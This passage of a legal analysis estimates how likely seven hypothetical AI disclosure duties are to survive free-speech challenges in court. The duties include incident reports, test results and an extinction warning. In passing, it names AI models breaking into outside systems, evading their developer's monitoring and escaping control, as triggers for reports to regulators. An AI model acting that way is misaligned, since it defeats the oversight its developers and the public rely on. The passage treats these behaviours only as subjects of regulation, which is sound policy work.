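3. Tell the state within 15 days if a model kills or seriously injures someone, if somebody steals its weights, or if it breaks into an outside computer system.
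4. Assess the catastrophic risk from each new model and publish a summary, including the conclusion.
5. Publish the probability, as a percentage, that the company's models will cause a catastrophe within ten years.
6. Publish the chief executive's personal estimate of that probability.
7. Display this sentence in the chatbot's window: "WARNING: Advanced AI could cause human extinction."

The percentages below are rough estimates of each duty's chance of surviving if a developer sued in California and asked for a preliminary injunction against all seven. They account for an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, are based on the cases as of early December 2026, and assume that the court treats AB 2013's training data summaries as commercial speech. If xAI wins on that point, the chances for the framework and the test results would fall by about half.

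### A framework the company already has

It is unclear whether a safety framework is commercial speech. In *X Corp.* the Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech because they are part of its agreement with users. Users don't agree to a safety framework when they open a chatbot account. But a hospital choosing between models may well read one, and a promise to test every model before release is a claim about the product's quality.

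The remaining duty, to post the document, is easier for the state to defend. What the document contains is a fact, and the state hasn't chosen its topics. Posting it is almost no burden if the company can redact its trade secrets. A court would probably apply the Zauderer test or intermediate scrutiny. The closest comparison is the part of AB 587 that X's settlement left in force, which still requires platforms to post their terms of service. This duty has about an 85 percent chance of surviving a challenge.

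A company could also escape a duty to publish its existing framework by deleting the framework or replacing it with generalities, which would leave the public worse informed. SB 53 prevents this by requiring large developers to write a framework on ten listed topics, but that requirement carries some legal risk. The list looks a little like AB 587's list of categories, though the security of model weights is hardly a politically divisive topic. A developer with no view on which capabilities would make a model catastrophic also has to form one. The duty to justify changes to the framework is the most vulnerable to challenge, because the Ninth Circuit and the New York judge in X's case both treated disclosing reasons differently from disclosing policies. SB 53's framework duty as a whole still seems likely to survive, with a probability of perhaps 70 percent.

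### Results of named tests

Suppose the agency requires developers to test each model on 300 specified hacking tasks and publish how many it completes. The figure describes what customers are buying, so Judge Bernal's reasoning about training data would apply. The figure is also factual, because the agency has fixed the method and an auditor who repeated the test should get about the same score.

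The agency would need to name the test carefully. A score of 210 out of 300 on a "computer security test" is fairly neutral. The same score on a "Catastrophic Cyberattack Index" implies a conclusion that the company may reject, and the company's lawyers would cite the glyphosate case. Letting the company comment beside the score would help the state defend the law.

Most of the companies concerned already publish results like these. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cited the system cards or model cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI itself to argue that AB 2013's burden is small. But some tests would cost much more. To learn whether a model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, a company has to recruit people, train supervisors and run a controlled experiment for weeks. Requiring a test like that for every minor update would make a lawsuit more likely.

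Courts seem most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a law requiring AI companies to disclose test scores. The closest precedent is the part of *Sanchez* that let California keep its disclosure rule for companies' own emissions. The first state to require AI test scores won't have studies like the ones California relied on, so it would need other evidence, perhaps that hospitals and banks already ask for the scores before signing a contract.

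Tests also go out of date. Once every new model completes 298 of the 300 tasks, the results no longer help anyone choose between models, and the state would struggle to show that publishing them advances its interest. An agency can replace a test that has become too easy, but if the statute specifies the test, the legislature has to pass another law to change it. If an agency chooses the test, the duty to publish results has about an 80 percent chance of surviving a court challenge.

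### Incident reports

Reports of serious incidents are the most likely of the seven disclosures to survive a court challenge, with a chance of 90 percent or a little more. They go to officials, and the duty to report depends on facts, such as whether the model got into someone else's computer system. Corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so a company can't use it to avoid reporting its own failures.

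The disclosure doesn't propose a sale, but a court would probably follow *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-price case, and treat the disclosure as commercial speech. It would then apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test. To comply, a company would only have to fill out a short form.

SB 53's incident rule requires more judgment, because one of its four categories depends on whether a model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A legislature could instead require a report whenever a model evades its developer's monitoring outside a test. That would remove most of the judgment and probably cover more incidents. The hypothetical law's category for break-ins would also have included the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover.

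### The company's own risk assessment

In a summary under the fourth duty, a company might report that testers checked whether the model could help untrained people make a nerve agent, that people using the model did slightly better than people using a search engine, and that the company's filters stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests. The company might then conclude that the risk of mass casualties is low enough to release the model. Only that conclusion is a risk judgment, and it is probably the part of the summary the public most wants.

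California would argue that the disclosures concern physical harm from the company's own product. It would say that a model that helps someone poison a city has failed as a product, and that no one disputes that this is bad. In his opinion on the Design Code, Smith objected that businesses had to judge harms from speech, including other people's speech, that were "disconnected from any economic transaction." He also allowed that reports on other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

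The state can also point to older laws that compel risk judgments about physical danger. Federal law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to send owners a notice that includes an evaluation of the risk. Chemical plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances must calculate a worst-case release and estimate how many people live within its reach. No court appears to have struck down either requirement on free speech grounds.

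The company would first cite *Sanchez*. In passages that WilmerHale quotes, the Ninth Circuit held that SB 261 compelled "subjective ideological assessments" and made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question." The reports SB 261 required were also about each company's own business, and they covered physical dangers such as floods, so the state can't win just by showing that the harm is physical.

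An AI developer's lawyers would have good arguments for distinguishing its risk disclosures from those required by older laws. A recall notice concerns a defect that the company has already found in a particular car. A chemical plant estimating a toxic gas release follows Environmental Protection Agency instructions to assume that its largest container empties in ten minutes. An engineer can do that calculation without holding any opinion about the chemical industry. There is no agreed equivalent for a language model, so the developer has to decide which disasters to consider and how much reassurance to take from a good test result.

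The company might also compare AI misuse to Scope 3 emissions, which the court called "diffuse third-party conduct." For example, a model contributes to a nerve agent attack only if a criminal uses it to make the agent. This argument works better for misuse than for a model that escapes its developer's control, where there may be no third party. Even for misuse, the company would be reporting what its own model can do and how well its filters work, both of which it has tested, whereas a manufacturer may have no direct contact with its suppliers' suppliers.

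The state seems to have the better argument, but the closer precedent, *Sanchez*, favors the company. SB 261 required companies to say how climate change should affect their strategies, which is a policy question, whereas this duty requires them to judge, for example, whether a filter will stop a determined chemist, which is a hard engineering question. Even so, a judge who wants to follow *Sanchez* closely may find it enough that this duty also requires a prediction, on a subject the state chose, during a political debate over AI regulation.

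The state's case is weaker on the remaining questions. It could argue that the summary is factual because the company is reporting a conclusion it has already reached. But the hypothetical law makes the company carry out the assessment, so the company may not have reached any conclusion beforehand. Weakening the duty slightly wouldn't fix this. The Design Code required businesses to answer its questions only "to the extent applicable," but Smith replied that a business still had to ask itself whether the risk existed.

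The summary probably isn't uncontroversial either, although a company can hardly dispute its own conclusion. Smith held that a business's opinion about harm to children was not "purely factual and uncontroversial," even though the business was free to conclude that there was no harm. The burden is moderate. Writing ten pages is cheap for a company with billions in revenue, but defending them in court may be expensive.

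The Zauderer test is therefore practically out of reach, and the result depends on whether the court chooses intermediate or strict scrutiny. Suppose the chance that it treats the summary as commercial speech is 50 percent. Under intermediate scrutiny the duty might have a 75 percent chance, because the state's interest is obviously substantial and it doesn't have to use the least restrictive method. Under strict scrutiny, 15 percent seems generous enough. The overall chance is then

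0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.45.

Most of the uncertainty is in the first number, the chance of commercial-speech treatment. If that chance is 35 percent, the total falls to 36 percent, and if it is 65 percent, the total rises to 54 percent.

SB 53 may be slightly more likely to survive than the invented law, because the developer summarises assessments made under a framework it wrote. New York's version may have a better chance still, perhaps 55 percent. Judge Cronan's broad view of commercial speech doesn't bind other judges there, but the Second Circuit upheld mercury labels long ago and isn't bound by *Sanchez*.

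If a court struck down SB 53's requirement for risk summaries, most of the law would probably survive. Under California law, a court asks whether it can remove the invalid part without changing the wording of the rest, whether the rest still works, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest on its own. Courts normally keep the valid parts of a law that has a severability clause. SB 53 has one, unlike California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, and its rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers don't depend on the summaries.

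### Could preventing mass deaths satisfy strict scrutiny?

Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest on any view, but the risk is hard to prove. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court refused to defer to the legislature's prediction of harm because a state facing strict scrutiny bears the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice." To defend an AI disclosure law under that standard, California would have to identify an actual problem and show that the compelled speech was necessary to solve it, even though the catastrophe the law aims to prevent has never happened.

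The Supreme Court has deferred more to the government where national security is involved. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it shut out of the United States, and gave substantial weight to the government's prediction about how China might use the data. But the Court applied intermediate scrutiny, and it was deferring to Congress and the president. A state can claim less expertise about foreign attacks, so a federal version of the duty might do better than California's.

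Even with good evidence of danger, the state has to explain why nothing milder would work. A judge could point to voluntary disclosure and direct regulation, the alternatives in *Sanchez* as Morrison Foerster describes it, and add confidential reports, state testing, and prosecution of companies that lie. The hypothetical statute also contains three milder alternatives, since it already gives the public the framework and test results and gives officials the incident reports. The company will ask why it must also provide an opinion.

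California's answer would depend on the purpose it gives for the summary. If the purpose is to prevent disasters, a safety rule or a confidential report to people who can act on it looks more effective than publishing the summary online. If the purpose is to inform the public, publication is necessary, but then the interest is transparency, which the Ninth Circuit has never treated as compelling by itself. The state could try to connect the two purposes by arguing that publication lets outside scientists find mistakes in the developer's reasoning before a model goes on sale. That is its most promising argument, and an example of an outsider catching a dangerous error this way would make it much stronger.

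An alternative counts only if it would serve the law's purpose about as well, and California could argue that its officials lack the expertise and access to replace the developer's assessment. A judge might accept that argument for a model close to the developer's own danger threshold, but seems less likely to accept it for every new model, including those plainly less capable than products already on the market. A duty limited to models that reach a stated score on dangerous tasks would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

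### What if companies already publish these assessments?

A company that already publishes risk assessments voluntarily can still object to a law that requires them. Many pupils in the flag-salute cases would have saluted anyway, but the requirement was still unconstitutional. A disclosure law also lets the state penalise a company for wording it was previously free to choose.

If a company already publishes the information a law requires, the burden looks small, and the company can have difficulty showing that the law harms it at all. xAI's frontier AI framework, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites, is dated 30 December 2025, the day after xAI sued over AB 2013 and two days before SB 53 took effect. A company that had published much of what SB 53 requires, and had not challenged SB 53, would have some trouble persuading a judge a year later that it urgently needed relief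 from the law.

If developers already publish risk assessments voluntarily, that helps a company challenging the law under strict scrutiny, because voluntary disclosure is a working alternative to a mandate. The state would have to show what the voluntary disclosures leave out, company by company if possible. The legislature's general finding about gaps is a start, but a table showing which developers left out which results would be much stronger evidence.

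### A percentage

The fifth duty requires a company to give a number instead of explaining in its own words why it thinks a model is safe enough. This removes most of the freedom that makes the risk summary defensible.

Banks and insurers publish estimates of future losses, but they usually have long records of past ones. An AI developer would have to build its estimate from guesses. Suppose it multiplies four probabilities: that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack, that the model gives it essential help, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack kills enough people to count. If the developer's experts can defend any value between 3 and 30 percent for each probability, the product is between about 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 120. Two honest companies with the same evidence could publish figures that differ by a factor of 10,000.

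A numerical risk estimate, such as "0.8 percent", isn't factual in the sense *Zauderer* requires, and it is highly controversial. Publishing it would take little effort, but newspapers would report the figure widely and plaintiffs would cite it in lawsuits against the developer. Customers might find it interesting, but after *X Corp.* that doesn't make it commercial speech. A court would very probably apply strict scrutiny, and the closest case is the part of *Sanchez* on SB 261. The state would also have trouble explaining how such an unreliable number prevents harm. A requirement to publish one has about a 10 percent chance of surviving a court challenge.

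A legislature that wants numerical risk estimates could instead require companies to disclose any they have already made and used in deciding whether to release a model. That requirement is closer to the one in the Fifth Circuit's share-buyback case and might have a 40 percent chance of surviving a court challenge. But companies would probably stop writing such estimates down, which would make their own decisions worse.

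### The chief executive's personal estimate

The sixth duty, which makes an individual executive announce a belief about the fate of humanity, has less than a 5 percent chance of surviving a challenge. The nearest precedents are *Wooley*, the licence plate case, and Smith's example in *X Corp.* of a law that made a company reveal its managers' politics. The statement isn't commercial, and it is factual only in the sense that the executive does hold some belief. Complying takes little effort, but under *Wooley* that doesn't excuse an intrusion on conscience.

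To defend a law that makes AI companies disclose risk judgments, a state's best comparison is the federal rule that chief executives of public companies personally certify their financial reports. But that rule only makes executives vouch for a company document, to the best of their knowledge. It doesn't require them to give a view on the future of civilisation.

The duty would add little anyway, because several AI executives have offered such estimates voluntarily. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A legislative committee that wanted an estimate could also call an executive to a hearing and ask for one.

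### A warning about extinction

A warning in a chatbot's window is more clearly commercial speech than a risk summary is, because customers see it while using the product. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the glyphosate warning was commercial speech. The seventh duty would therefore probably face only intermediate scrutiny, a milder test than the chief executive's estimate would face, but it would probably still have less than a 5 percent chance of surviving a court challenge.

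A warning that AI "could cause human extinction" is hard to call false, but customers would take it as a statement about the chatbot they are using. Scientists disagree about this claim far more than they did about the cancer risk of glyphosate, the herbicide in *NAWG v. Bonta*. The warning would also be permanent, and a company would have to show it to every user even if it thinks the claim is nonsense. The state has less burdensome ways to convey its message, as the court said of California in *NAWG*.

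Courts upheld graphic cigarette warnings on much stronger evidence than exists for a warning about extinction from AI, and LawAI notes that the Supreme Court declined to revisit those rulings. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, upheld a county rule requiring gun shops to hand out a suicide-prevention pamphlet. Research supported the pamphlet's statement that access to firearms is a risk factor for suicide. No comparable research exists on extinction from AI. A state that wants an on-screen disclosure could more safely require a link to the developer's own test results.

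### Does the drafting advice still hold?

In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, connect the disclosure to the company's products or services, and avoid making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. This advice has mostly held up after *Sanchez*, which came five months later, but each part now needs a qualification.

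Whether a law asks for facts explains the outcomes for SB 261 and for companies' own emissions. It doesn't explain why California lost on Scope 3 emissions, where the law also asked for figures, but the company didn't have them. So a legislature should ask for facts that are in the company's own records or that the company can produce by following a set procedure. For example, a law requiring AI developers to report how customers use an openly downloadable model would have the same problem as the Scope 3 requirement.

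The advice about products is too narrow, because the court accepted disclosure of emissions from a company's operations, which aren't features of any product, on the ground that the figures matter to investors. The same reasoning could help a state defend required reports on models that a company uses only in-house, if the legislature collects evidence that investors care about them. SB 53's findings are about public safety, so California would have to add this argument later. The advice is also too hopeful, because SB 261 failed even though its disclosures were connected to the company's business.

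After the climate case, a useful rule for framing disclosure requirements is that a state may specify how companies measure something but should not require their opinions on a topic it chooses.

The fourth duty could be rewritten to require the developer to publish, for each new model, the dangerous capabilities it tested, the method, the results, the safeguards in place at release, the thresholds in its framework, and whether the results crossed them. For the last item, the company would compare two numbers or descriptions it already has. This version might have a 70 to 75 percent chance of surviving a challenge, and it would be more useful to scientists than a paragraph of reassurance. The public would lose the company's overall conclusion, including any doubts its staff had about whether the tests measured the right thing. A legislature could require that conclusion in a separate section,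 with a severability clause, so that a court could strike down that section without affecting the rest.

The order in which states pass such laws may also matter. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute can create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend. If a state required the extinction warning first, it would probably lose in court quickly, and the opinion might describe AI risks as speculative in language that developers would quote against SB 53.

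| Duty | Commercial? | Factual? | Uncontroversial? | Burden | Likely review | Closest case | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety framework | Probably | Yes | Mostly | Light | Zauderer or intermediate | *X Corp.*, on existing policies | 85% |
| Results of named tests | Probably | Yes, if the state fixes the method | Yes, if the labels are neutral | Light to moderate | Intermediate | *Sanchez*, on a company's own emissions | 80% |
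| Incident reports to the state | Probably | Yes | Yes | Light | Intermediate or milder | *Stolfi* | 90% or more |
| Summary of the company's risk assessment | Unclear | Partly | Probably not | Moderate | Intermediate or strict | *Sanchez*, on SB 261 | 45% |
| Probability of catastrophe | Probably not | No | No | Easy to write, costly to defend | Strict | *Sanchez*, on SB 261 | 10% |
| Chief executive's estimate | No | Barely | No | Little effort, but personal | Strict | *Wooley* | Under 5% |
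| State-written extinction warning | Yes | No | No | Heavy | Intermediate | *NAWG v. Bonta* | Under 5% |
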